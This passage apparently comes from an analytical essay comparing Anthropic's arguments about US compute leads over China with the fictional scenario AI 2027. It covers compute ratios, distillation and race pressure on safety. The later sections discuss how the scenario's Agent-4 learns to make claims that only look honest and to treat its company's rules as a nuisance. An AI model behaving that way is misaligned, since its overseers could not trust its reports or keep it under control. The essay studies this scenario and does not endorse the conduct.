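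The 12 to 24 months fit the lag formula well. At 3.4-fold annual growth, a 12-month lead requires 3.4 times the rival's compute and a 24-month lead nearly 12 times. Anthropic cites a study estimating that with stronger restrictions America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The match is partly luck, because that ratio compares countries while the race is between projects, and China could reduce the ratio between projects by merging its own. The two-to-one ratio in *AI 2027* gives a 7-month lead, which is closer to Anthropic's second scenario than to its first.

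Anthropic and AI 2027 both hold that compute advantages compound, and more strongly as AI does more of the research, but they differ on what lets China keep up. In AI 2027, DeepCent relies on one theft of a finished model, while the Chinese labs in Anthropic's account rely on steady access to American chips and on distillation. Better security at one company might stop the theft but not distillation, which works through models that the public can use.

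Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. The committee's October debate illustrates this. Anthropic adds that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In both endings of *AI 2027*, however, an American advantage makes China want a deal and makes the American side less interested in one. The scenario is fiction and doesn't prove how governments would behave, but it describes a risk in the large lead that Anthropic recommends.

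### Why the leader's AI is misaligned

AI 2027 attributes Agent-4's misalignment to its training, not to OpenBrain's share of compute. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a few areas with checkable answers, it also rewards claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up caring about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. A company with 5 percent of the world's chips could expect the same result from the same training, although it would take longer.

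In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain also protects people mostly by changing its methods. It gives up the private, unreadable form of reasoning that made Agent-4 more capable and brings in dozens of outside researchers. Extra compute helps it make up for the less capable design, and the merger with its rivals brings in more people, but the switch to readable reasoning comes first and doesn't depend on the merger.

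A project's share affects safety mainly by limiting how much time the project can spend on it. In January 2028, DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4. With a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a safety method that can be ready quickly and won't make the model much weaker. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. The Chinese leadership picks one that seems right to everyone present, but it doesn't work.
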